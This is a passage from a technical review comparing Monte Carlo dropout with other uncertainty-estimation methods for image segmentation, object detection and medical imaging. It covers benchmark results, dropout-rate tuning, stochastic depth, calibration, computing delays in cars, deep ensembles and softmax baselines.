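Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects. Random scores get an average precision equal to the share of unknown-object pixels in the images. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown-object pixels.

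| Method | Real objects, average precision | Real objects, false positives | Pasted objects, average precision | Pasted objects, false positives | IoU on Cityscapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.3% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 80.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| MC dropout | 9.8% | 38.5% | 48.7% | 15.5% | 73.8% |
| "Unknown" class | 10.3% | 22.1% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 70.4% |
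| Dirichlet network | 34.3% | 47.4% | 31.3% | 84.6% | 70.5% |
| Feature density | 4.3% | 47.2% | 62.1% | 17.4% | 80.3% |

Dropout was clearly better than softmax entropy on both sets, and it needed no examples of unknown objects. It was also steadier than the feature-density method. When Blum and colleagues changed how they blended a new batch of objects into the images, the average precision of the feature-density method fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while dropout's rose from 52.1% to 54.7%.

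Blum and colleagues conclude that no method they tried was accurate enough for safety-critical use. In the real photographs, only about 0.3% of the pixels belonged to unknown objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of these, dropout also flags 38.5% of the other pixels, so fewer than one in 100 flagged pixels belongs to an unknown object.

Dropout also appeared to lower IoU by 6.5 points. Some of that difference may have another cause, because the softmax results came from an existing network with a larger main component than the network the researchers trained for dropout.

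Later papers have mostly reused this one result. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) lists the methods on the leaderboard in November 2020, when the only dropout entry was still the one from 2019. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) repeats the same figures, apart from an apparent misprint. Several published comparisons can therefore look like independent evidence against dropout, although they all depend on one implementation.

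### Wrong labels in fog

Blum and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty estimates could be used to detect misclassified pixels of any kind. They combined real photographs of foggy roads with images from two collections chosen for difficulty or variety. On this test, softmax did about as well as dropout.

| Score | Average precision for wrong pixels | Best separation | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
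| Softmax entropy | 68.4% | 43.5 | 45.5% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 70.4% | 40.7 | 30.3% |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 73.8% | 41.6 | 30.3% |

Dropout seems to do better on average precision, but its network labelled the images much less accurately, with an IoU of 30.3% compared with 45.5%. When more pixels are wrong, a larger share of any flagged group will be wrong too, so average precision rises even if the score is no better at detecting errors. The softmax was slightly ahead in the "best separation" column, which should not have this problem. That column appears to show the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the percentage of wrong pixels flagged and the percentage of right pixels flagged.

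A car with the dropout network would also have more errors to catch. Suppose the dropout network mislabels 55% of the pixels in a foggy scene and another network mislabels 40%. If both flag 70% of their errors, the dropout network leaves 16.5% of the image wrong and unflagged, and the other leaves 12%.

Predictive entropy did better than mutual information here, probably because mutual information measures only how much the passes disagree. If every pass gives a grey shape in fog equal odds of being a car or a van, mutual information is low even though the prediction is uncertain.

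### Obstacles on unfamiliar roads

The *Lost & Found* photographs resemble the training data except for the obstacles. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used more varied scenes to test networks trained on Cityscapes. Its anomaly set has 100 pictures from around the world with animals, strange vehicles and other unknown objects. Its obstacle set has 327 pictures of things such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead. The road surfaces vary, and some scenes are in snow or at night.

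They counted whole objects as well as pixels. For each method, they flagged pixels using the threshold that best balanced pixel-level precision and recall, then joined neighbouring flagged pixels into regions. An obstacle counted as found if the flagged regions matched its outline with an overlap of more than 25%. A flagged region counted as false if 25% or less of it lay on a real obstacle.

| Method | Average precision | False-positive rate | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions |
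| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 16.6% | 133 | 1,494 |
| MC dropout | 3.7% | 50.6% | 37 | 2,782 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 53 | 3,758 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 102 | 743 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 309 | 580 |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 255 | 352 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 252 | 151 |

Dropout missed more than 90% of the obstacles and produced about 75 false regions for each one it found. The last four methods in the table were built for this kind of task. Image resynthesis, road inpainting and SynBoost use a second network to recreate parts of the scene, then look for places where the result differs from the photograph. Maximised entropy trains the labelling network to give evenly spread probabilities on objects from an unrelated set of images. Maximised entropy and SynBoost had extra training data showing unfamiliar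 objects, but road inpainting found 309 obstacles without any.

Dropout's performance relative to softmax confidence varied widely between the test sets. The table gives the average precision on the two sets above and on two selections from *Lost & Found*.

| Test set | Softmax confidence | MC dropout | Maximised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lost & Found*, Fishyscapes selection | 5.6% | 14.4% | 44.3% |
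| *Lost & Found*, obstacles on the road | 30.1% | 36.2% | 77.9% |
| Anomalies, worldwide | 28.0% | 28.9% | 85.5% |
| Obstacles, varied roads | 15.7% | 3.7% | 85.1% |

Dropout was ahead on German streets in clear weather, about level on pictures from around the world, and well behind on roads with unusual surfaces and lighting. A plausible explanation is that dropout's passes disagree about anything unfamiliar, including harmless wet asphalt or snow, so a stuffed toy no longer stands out from the road around it. Chan and colleagues blame a similar effect for the poor results of two other methods, but they do not explain dropout's results. The image sets also differ in the size and type of their objects, so the pattern is only suggestive.

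Even on the German streets, dropout did worse than softmax confidence on one measure. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, dropout also flagged 47.8% of ordinary pixels on one *Lost & Found* selection and 36.0% on the other, compared with 40.5% and 33.2% for softmax confidence. Dropout seems to have made the easier objects stand out more without helping much with the hardest.

The ensemble's poor results here are weak evidence about ensembles in general. On the first *Lost & Found* selection, its average precision was 0.3%, which is what random scores would get. Gustafsson and colleagues found that ensembles did better than dropout on real streets, although they tested known classes. The problem here may have been the particular networks or the way their disagreement was scored, and a similar problem could partly explain dropout's low scores.

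Dropout produced 8.5 false regions per image on the obstacle set, which would mean 85 false alarms a second at ten frames a second. Maximised entropy produced about one for every two images, or more than 16,000 an hour at the same frame rate. Real systems could discard many of these by following objects over time and checking other sensors, and a normal drive would presumably be easier than these images. But Chan and colleagues chose the threshold using the correct answers, so it was as favourable as it could be.

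These figures exclude another 85 images that Chan and colleagues collected at night and in conditions such as snowstorms, because those images differed so much from the training data. Better methods may have appeared since 2021, which would put dropout further behind the best.

### Confident mistakes about traffic signs

Naming an object that fills the picture is simpler than locating objects around a car. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, classified photographs of German traffic signs into 43 types. They also used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

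Two proposed measures evaluate systems that switch to a fallback when the network is uncertain. The remaining error rate is the share of all images on which the network is confident but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is confident and right. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images of road signs, is confident about 910 and gets ten of those wrong. Its remaining error rate is 1%, its remaining accuracy rate is 90%, and the other 9% go to the fallback. Reporting both rates prevents a network from looking safe merely because it is never confident.

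Henne and colleagues tested dropout with 100 passes and an ensemble of seven networks. The ensemble had the best trade-off on all three datasets. On traffic signs, dropout performed similarly to plain softmax confidence, which did better than they had expected. With a strict enough threshold, dropout could make fewer confident errors than softmax, but with more fallbacks.

Reducing confident errors can mean sending many images to the fallback. On CIFAR-10, when confident errors fell from almost 12% of the images to 2%, the network was confident and right on only 75%. The remaining 23% would have gone to the fallback.

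The results for dropout come from a small network with six layers. When Henne and colleagues tried a larger one, its predictions hardly varied between dropout passes on any of the three datasets, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspect that the larger network had learned many redundant paths to the same answer, so switching some of them off changed little. On CIFAR-10, the larger network also had more need of better uncertainty estimates, because its softmax confidence was much less reliable than the small network's.

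These measures weight all errors equally, so reading a 50 km/h limit as 60 counts as much as reading a stop sign as the end of a restriction. Every test sign belonged to one of the 43 known types, so the results don't cover damaged or foreign signs.

### Boxes that move between passes

Labelling pixels makes dropout easy to apply, because every pass gives an answer for the same pixel. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes with class probabilities, and the list changes from pass to pass. A box may shift, split, disappear or get a different class. Before measuring any disagreement, the software has to decide which boxes refer to the same object:

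1. Run several passes and collect all of the boxes.
2. Group boxes whose overlap, measured by IoU, exceeds a threshold.
3. Average the class probabilities within each group and calculate their entropy.
4. Measure how much the position and size of the boxes vary within the group.

The threshold in the second step is hard to choose. If a distant pedestrian's box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and it moves sideways by 7 pixels in the next pass, the IoU is 650/1,350, or 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat the two boxes as different people and record no disagreement about either one's position. A car 200 pixels wide that moves by the same amount has an IoU of 0.93. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would group the pedestrian's two boxes together, but it would also merge two people of that size standing 10 pixels apart, whose boxes have an IoU of 0.33.

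The average probability is also ambiguous when some passes miss an object. Suppose three out of ten passes detect a pedestrian, each with a probability of 0.9. Averaging only those three gives 0.9, which looks like a confident detection, but counting the seven empty passes as zeros gives 0.27. The planner could respond very differently to these two figures.

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, used this kind of grouping to handle unknown objects. They rejected detections with high entropy and got better precision and recall than with an ordinary detector. They tested it on synthetic images and on recordings from a robot on a campus, so the result may not carry over to traffic. High entropy can reveal that a detector has mistaken a fallen mattress for a car, but the method can't help if the detector misses the mattress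 entirely, because there is then no detection to reject.

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, combined dropout with learned noise in a lidar vehicle detector. Epistemic uncertainty was related to detection accuracy, and aleatoric uncertainty depended on a vehicle's distance and how much of it was hidden, roughly as expected from Kendall and Gal's definitions. A planner could use these estimates to leave more room around a car whose position is doubtful, but again only after the detector has found the car.

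The road tests above used older kinds of network, while many newer detectors use transformers and combine images from several cameras into a single view from above. *The Road to Safety* still described MC dropout in 2024 as widely adopted because it is flexible and simple to implement. But in the comparison by Turkoglu and colleagues, dropout made pretrained image transformers less accurate, so a manufacturer would have to test dropout again on a new detector.

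More passes can recover some missed objects. If a detector finds a certain pedestrian in 5% of its passes, there is a 60% chance that all ten passes will miss her, but only an 8% chance that all 50 will. To catch her, though, the car would have to act on a box that appears in only two or three passes out of 50, and it would then also act on many false boxes. If the network's features do not respond to her at all, more passes will not produce a box.

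A pixel map of uncertainty could back up the detector, but it would probably need a better source than dropout, whose pixel scores missed 351 obstacles in Chan and colleagues' test.

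## How much depends on the dropout settings and the computing budget?

Some of MC dropout's poor results come from poor settings. A dropout rate that suits one network can work badly in another, so a test with a single untuned rate may underestimate how well the method can work. But tuning mainly corrects the overall size of the uncertainty. There is much less evidence that tuning raises uncertainty on the inputs the model is likely to get wrong under distribution shift. Tuning also cannot remove theoretical limits, such as the low spread of predictions between two regions of training data in a network with one hidden layer.

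### The dropout rate

The medical and driving experiments above used dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.7. The earlier variance formula for a single layer implies that raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.7 triples the spread, even though the weights, and therefore what the network has learned, stay the same.

Training adapts the weights to the dropout rate, but the spread of the predictions still depends on that rate. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) studies a network that adds up 500 equal weights to estimate a single number. Like Osband, Verdoja and Kyrki found that the spread depends on the rate and the size of the network but not on the amount of data. It also grows in proportion to the predicted value. After training, the standard deviation is about 2.2% of the prediction at a rate of 0.2 and 4.5% at a rate of 0.5. If such a network estimated distances at a rate of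 0.2, it would report a standard deviation of 2.2 metres at 100 metres and 0.22 metres at 10 metres, whether or not it was less accurate at the longer distance.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by training the network on 3,200 numbers with an average of 10. When they raised the standard deviation of those numbers from 1 to 10, the variance between passes at a dropout rate of 0.2 rose only from 0.058 to 0.076. Their formula predicts 0.050 in both cases. They attributed the differences to sampling noise, but their million passes would leave an error of only about 0.1%, so slightly unequal weights after training are a more likely cause.

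A network with several layers behaved similarly, but including a bias (a constant added to the output) in its last layer could remove the uncertainty. The network had to learn a constant value of 0.5 from noisy examples. With the bias, training set all the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias, so every pass gave the same output. Without it, the passes disagreed, and more so at the higher dropout rate.

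Verdoja and Kyrki used toy networks and did not test them under distribution shift. But the link between spread and predicted value could matter in a clinic, because it affects the ranking of cases. If a network estimates tumour volumes, ranking patients by spread could be little more than ranking them by tumour size.

Large image classifiers can tolerate only a little dropout. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, found that a rate of 0.1 worked best for their networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 0.1 did badly, and they had to use 0.05. One possible reason is that the noise builds up from layer to layer. If each of 18 layers had a rate of 0.1, a path through one unit per layer would stay intact in only 15% of passes, compared with 40% at a rate of 0.05.

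The table compares ordinary networks with ten-pass MC dropout at these rates. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result first. The AUROC measures how well the confidence of the final prediction detects failures.

| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% / 67.7% | 0.021 / 0.087 | 0.794 / 0.797 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 73.6% / 77.0% | 0.262 / 0.114 | 0.793 / 0.828 |
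| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% / 82.9% | 0.082 / 0.166 | 0.877 / 0.768 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.4% / 65.6% | 0.064 / 0.012 | 0.855 / 0.856 |

Dropout more than halved AlexNet's calibration error but doubled that of ResNet-18 on the same photographs. On ImageNet, dropout was the best calibrated of the seven methods Osawa and colleagues compared, but only after what they call excessive tuning. On CIFAR-10 it was usually underconfident, which suggests that the dropout rate was too high for some of the networks. For LeNet-5 they show results at rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 might have suited ResNet-18 better. They were promoting a rival method, but their difficulty in finding a good rate still suggests that dropout is hard to tune.

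They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers and of scenes such as rooms. ResNet-18 with dropout correctly had high entropy on these images, but it also had high entropy on familiar photographs, so high entropy was a poor sign that an image was unfamiliar. Across the networks, neither dropout nor the alternative methods were consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images.

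### The layers, and networks trained without dropout

Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout away from the last layer when outputs vary widely, because the layers after the last dropout can weaken the link between spread and predicted value. There seems to be no general rule for object detectors. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tried dropout in different parts of three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

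In the table, the ranking score is the average precision of the detections that remain as one discards more of the most uncertain ones. A higher score is better.

| Detector | ECE, dropout in early layers | ECE, dropout in late layers | Ranking, early | Ranking, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.109 | 0.077 | 0.731 | 0.818 |

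Late dropout was clearly better for RT-DETRx, which uses a transformer. For Faster R-CNN, early dropout was slightly better on both measures. These figures are averages over several settings, and Müller and colleagues left out settings that made a detector too inaccurate, so small differences are weak evidence that one placement is better.

Many current image networks use little or no dropout, and switching it on in a network that never trained with it can badly harm its performance. Müller and colleagues took working networks and trained them further with dropout active. With only minimal further training, the detectors tolerated a dropout rate of only about 0.01. After 20 passes through the data, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx worked at rates of up to 0.2. This fits the loss of accuracy in Turkoglu's pretrained transformers.

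### Skipping whole layers

Modern networks often use stochastic depth instead of dropout. It relies on skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If x is the input and F(x) is the change that the block computes, then

output = x + b · F(x)/p, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

When b is 0, the input skips the block and passes through unchanged. Dividing by p keeps the average output the same. Ordinary stochastic depth uses this randomness only during training. Monte Carlo stochastic depth leaves it on afterwards, so each pass uses a different selection of blocks, and the software treats the results like those of MC dropout.

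Müller and colleagues justify the method with a version of Gal and Ghahramani's argument. They acknowledge that the divergence between their on/off distribution and a smooth prior is not properly defined, the same problem Hron and colleagues examined for dropout.

The two methods had similar accuracy on familiar COCO photographs, as measured by mean average precision (mAP). A detector has an mAP of 1 if it finds every object with well-placed boxes and makes no false detections.

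| Detector | Method | mAP | ECE | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

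Dropout was slightly more accurate, and stochastic depth ranked the detections better. The advantage in ranking may be smaller than it looks, because Müller and colleagues chose the setting with the best balance of mAP and ranking for each method, and those settings differ. The YOLOv8x results, for example, come from different layers, rates and confidence thresholds for keeping a box. A higher threshold discards doubtful boxes, which tends to improve the ranking score and lower the mAP. When averaged over all workable settings with randomness in only the last layer, the two methods' ranking scores on YOLOv8x were 0.824 and 0.826.

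Müller and colleagues then used COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of objects in bad weather and in paintings, cartoons, sketches, handmade models and tattoos. The table shows how much average entropy rose, compared with familiar photographs, for the two conditions at the ends of this range.

| Detector and method | mAP, familiar | mAP, weather | mAP, tattoos | Entropy, weather | Entropy, tattoos |
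| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, dropout | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.064 | +38% | +97% |
| Faster R-CNN, stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.161 | 0.054 | +46% | +113% |
| YOLOv8x, dropout | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.156 | +9% | +22% |
| YOLOv8x, stochastic depth | 0.491 | 0.407 | 0.148 | +9% | +21% |
| RT-DETRx, dropout | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.137 | +1% | +33% |
| RT-DETRx, stochastic depth | 0.437 | 0.380 | 0.135 | +3% | +33% |

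The choice of detector made far more difference than the choice between dropout and stochastic depth. Bad weather, the condition that matters most for driving, reduced RT-DETRx's accuracy by about an eighth but hardly changed its entropy. The entropy averages probably understate the uncertainty, because they include only boxes that passed the confidence threshold. Stochastic depth matched dropout under shift, but Müller and colleagues did not report how well the scores ranked errors on COCO-O, so their results don't show whether either method gives a useful warning.

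The paper calls stochastic depth computationally efficient but gives no timings. Its algorithm computes a block's output and then multiplies it by zero, so skipping a block saves no time. At the skip rates used for the main results, even a version that didn't compute skipped blocks would save at most about a fifth of the computation in the blocks that can be skipped.

### Learning the rate or adapting it to each image

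Trying many dropout rates on a large network takes a lot of computing. Concrete dropout, which Gal and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead learns a rate for each layer during training. Standard dropout switches each unit either on or off, so training can't adjust the rate in small steps. Concrete dropout replaces each switch with a random number between 0 and 1, usually very close to 0 or 1, so the loss changes smoothly with the rate.

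If training only had to fit the examples, it would often push the dropout rate towards zero, because a network without noise can fit them more closely. *Deep Bayesian Self-Training* (2018) explains that the objective also favours high entropy in the on/off switches, which pulls the rate towards 0.5. With more data, fitting the examples should count for more, so the rate can fall and the spread can shrink. This partly answers Osband's objection.

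*Which Model to Trust* (2021) reports that concrete dropout matches hand-tuned MC dropout on several tasks. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) reports that the learned dropout rates reach the same values from any starting point. Both findings suggest that concrete dropout can save the effort of searching for good rates, but neither shows how the uncertainty behaves under distribution shift. The rates also stay fixed after training, so the model uses the same ones for a grainy scan from a new hospital as for a familiar scan.

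*Rate-In* (2024) instead sets the dropout rates at prediction time, separately for each layer and input. It treats dropout as noise and measures how much information the noise removes as the signal passes through a layer. This measurement uses only the layer's own signals, so the method could set rates for scans from a new hospital without needing their correct diagnoses. But it measures how strongly dropout disturbs the network's features, and those features may already be wrong for the new scans. Testing whether the adapted rates help detect more errors would require images that differ from the training data and have known diagnoses.

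### Rescaling the uncertainty after training

A simpler fix is to rescale the uncertainty without changing the network. Laves and colleagues applied temperature scaling to MC dropout, using a single number (the temperature) for all passes. For a network that predicts quantities, a similar fix is to multiply every standard deviation by a constant. If the errors on held-out data are typically twice as large as the reported standard deviations, the constant is two.

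Multiplying the uncertainty estimates by a constant helps a car's planner but leaves the ranking of a clinic's cases unchanged. The constant can also be wrong under other conditions. Suppose a network's uncertainty estimate is 2 metres when its errors are typically 4 metres, so engineers double the estimate. If fog raises the typical error to 8 metres and the network's estimate stays at 2, the corrected figure is 4 metres, half what it should be.

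In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs, temperature scaling removed a smaller share of an ordinary network's calibration error at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. There is no obvious reason to expect rescaled dropout to avoid this problem, since its scaling constant is also set using familiar data.

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, train networks with a loss that penalises confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones. After training, they rescale the predictions, using one temperature to sharpen the more certain ones and another to soften the less certain ones. They built the method for networks that learn a normal distribution for each weight, and used MC dropout only for comparison.

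In their main test, networks sorted chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings. They measured the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. This share was 0.63 for MC dropout and 0.90 for the new training loss. But the measure is weak evidence of how well a method flags its errors. The dropout network was right on 93% of the X-rays, so it would have scored 0.93 by marking every prediction as certain. Its low score must mostly reflect correct answers that it marked as uncertain.

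Xu and colleagues tested their method under distribution shift, on 8,500 X-rays showing conditions absent from the training data, such as a collapsed lung. The entropy separated these from familiar X-rays with an AUROC of 0.711 before the two-temperature step and 0.745 after it, a modest result on a realistic problem. They did not include MC dropout in the comparison, so we don't yet know whether the two-temperature step would help a dropout network. They list other uncertainty methods as future work.

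### How many passes, and how long they take

A finite number of passes gives only an estimate of the spread. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from T passes has a typical relative error of 1/√(2(T − 1)). This is about 24% with 10 passes and 10% with 50. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many passes.

If two scans have true spreads of 0.10 and 0.12, estimates from ten passes each have about a 30% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. With 50 passes each, the chance is about 10%. The error can be larger for class probabilities, which often bunch near 0 and 1. If one pass in 50 gives a different diagnosis from the rest, ten passes will all agree 82% of the time.

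More forward passes can't correct a bad dropout rate. Müller and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 passes made little difference to their detectors.

In a car, repeated passes delay the response. Suppose one pass takes 20 milliseconds, passes run one after another, and the car travels at 30 metres per second. If dropout is present throughout the network, the computer has to repeat the whole computation, so thirty passes take 600 milliseconds, during which the car travels 18 metres. If dropout is present only in the last tenth of the computation, the computer can run the first nine-tenths once, store the result and repeat the rest. Thirty passes then take 18 + 30 × 2 = 78 milliseconds, during which the car travels about 2.3 metres.

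| Passes | Error in the spread | Whole network repeated | Last tenth repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 24% | 200 ms, 6.0 m | 38 ms, 1.1 m |
| 30 | 13% | 600 ms, 18 m | 78 ms, 2.3 m |
| 50 | 10% | 1,000 ms, 30 m | 118 ms, 3.5 m |

Running the whole network 30 times would use half of the 1.2 seconds that the car in the earlier braking example had to spare. Repeating only the last tenth of the network would leave most of that time, and the results for YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx suggest that late dropout doesn't necessarily give a worse ranking. But the early layers then compute the same features in every pass, so the spread across passes can't reflect uncertainty about those features.

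A clinic can usually wait for the repeated passes that dropout needs. At 20 milliseconds a pass, 100 passes take two seconds, which hardly matters for a scan that a doctor will read an hour later. An ensemble also needs one pass for each of its networks, and each network has to be trained separately.

Running passes in parallel can reduce the delay if the processor has room for several copies of the image. In the ideal case, a batch of ten takes no longer than a single 20-millisecond pass, so thirty passes would take 60 milliseconds. Measured times range from less than 2 milliseconds a pass for Leibig's retinal photographs to 150 for Kendall and Gal's street scenes. The difference comes partly from the networks and images, so it doesn't show how much time parallel running alone can save. A car's computer also runs other software and may have little room for extra copies.

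**Sampling-free approximations** calculate the spread without random passes. For a single layer, the earlier variance formula gives it exactly. For a deeper network, the software can carry an average and a variance through every layer, for example by assuming that the input to each ReLU unit follows a bell curve. If this doubled the work of a pass, the 20-millisecond network would need 40 milliseconds. These methods usually treat units as independent, but two units that receive signals from the same dropped unit vary together, so the calculated spread can be wrong. Even a perfect calculation would only match the spread from unlimited dropout passes, including its faults.

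Dedicated hardware could generate the random dropout masks on the chip, keep the shared early features in nearby memory and compute several passes in parallel. This would save time and energy but would not make the uncertainty estimates more accurate. For braking, the delay that matters is from the camera image to the planner, measured on the car's own computer with its other software running. For a detector, that delay includes the time needed to match up the boxes from different passes.

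## Do other methods give better uncertainty estimates?

Deep ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout when inputs differ from the training data, but training them takes several times as much compute. Most alternatives that need less compute than ensembles do well on one task, such as recognising unfamiliar images, but worse on another. Plain softmax confidence, which needs no extra compute, performs better relative to new methods than many papers introducing them suggest.

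### Networks trained separately

Unlike dropout's thinned networks, the members of a deep ensemble can each learn a different solution.

In the earlier example, a network treats a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer. Suppose each training run has a 60% chance of producing this shortcut. If it does, nearly all dropout passes repeat the mistake, so a developer who relies on dropout has about a 60% chance of getting no warning. If the developer instead trains five networks in independent runs, all five would learn the shortcut only 8% of the time, and otherwise at least one would disagree. But the runs share their training images. If almost every cancerous mole in those images had a ruler beside it, the chance per run might be 95%, and all five networks would then make the same mistake 77% of the time.

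Separate training also makes averaging more effective. If each member's error has variance s² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of M members has an error variance of

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If dropout passes have a correlation of 0.9, as they might, averaging them reduces the variance by at most 10%, however many are used. Averaging five networks with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 40%.

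An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five times the storage, and the manufacturer has to repeat all five runs whenever it updates the product. But an ensemble can be faster than dropout in use. If each pass takes 20 milliseconds, running five networks one after another takes 100 milliseconds, while 50 dropout passes through a whole network take a second.

The extra computation that ensembles need is worthwhile mainly under distribution shift. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared a single network with an ensemble of three on brain-tumour scans. On scans like the training data, the ensemble was only slightly better, mostly in calibration. On artificially corrupted scans, disagreement within the ensemble rose, while the single network's confidence did not respond. The rise was small in absolute terms, which would make it hard to choose a threshold.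 The study did not include dropout. Ensembles are not always better. Dropout was better at finding missed cases of severe retinopathy, and ensembles became just as overconfident when Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a patient's measurements.

One way to reduce the computation needed at run time is to train a single "student" network to imitate the ensemble's predictions and uncertainty. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, did this for labelling pixels and estimating depth in street and indoor scenes. He reports uncertainty estimates comparable or superior to the ensemble's with about a tenth of the computation. This method still requires training the ensemble first, and the student may fail to imitate it on kinds of input that neither was trained on.

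### Plain softmax confidence

Researchers who study wrong predictions, unfamiliar inputs and Bayesian uncertainty often have the same practical aim, but they had seldom tested their methods against one another. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from all of these fields on six image collections, using both convolutional networks, the older standard for images, and pretrained transformers. The dropout estimates used 50 passes through the network.

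They measured the error rate among the images a system accepts, at every possible referral rate, and averaged the results. This average is called the AURC, and lower is better. In the table, "dropout" means the softmax confidence averaged over the passes. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class.

| Test images | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, dropout | Transformer, Mahalanobis |
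| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph-node tissue, familiar hospitals | 1.0% | 0.7% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lymph-node tissue, new hospital | 14.3% | 15.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Wild animals, familiar species | 6.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Wild animals, with new species | 21.7% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 16.3% | 36.0% |
| House numbers, mixed with photographs of objects | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.9% |

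Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. They treat dropout's averaged softmax as one of the softmax baselines, so this conclusion is not evidence against dropout. With convolutional networks, it was often the better baseline. With transformers, it was much less reliable, and it did very badly on tissue from a new hospital. AURC also depends on how many mistakes the network makes, and adding dropout changes the network, so these figures do not show how much the repeated passes help on their own. The study did not include deep ensembles.

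It also showed that rounding alone could have made new methods appear to beat softmax in earlier comparisons. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which can round very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected failures with an AUROC of 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.95 at 64 bits.

AURC also has a flaw: it can change a lot when an error moves between ranks that make no practical difference. Suppose a system ranks ten images by confidence and gets one wrong. If the wrong image ranks first, the error rates as more images are accepted are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and their average, the AURC, is 29%. If it ranks second, the AURC is 19%. Moving the error from ninth place to tenth lowers the AURC by only about one point. For a clinic that accepted the top seven images, it would not matter whether the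 error ranked first or second, because the clinic would accept the wrong image either way.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a team that overlaps with Jaeger's, proposed dividing the accepted errors by all images instead of only the accepted ones. Each place in the ranking then counts equally. With accuracy a, the new measure is

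(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For a network with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, this is 1.85%. Raising either accuracy to 92% or the AUROC to 0.90 lowers it to about 1.4%. A method that ranks errors somewhat better is therefore no improvement if it lowers accuracy by a few points, as dropout did in Turkoglu's pretrained transformers.

When Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark, the three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, dropout's predictive entropy had scored better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images had caused this result. The table above is therefore more reliable for large differences between methods than for small ones.

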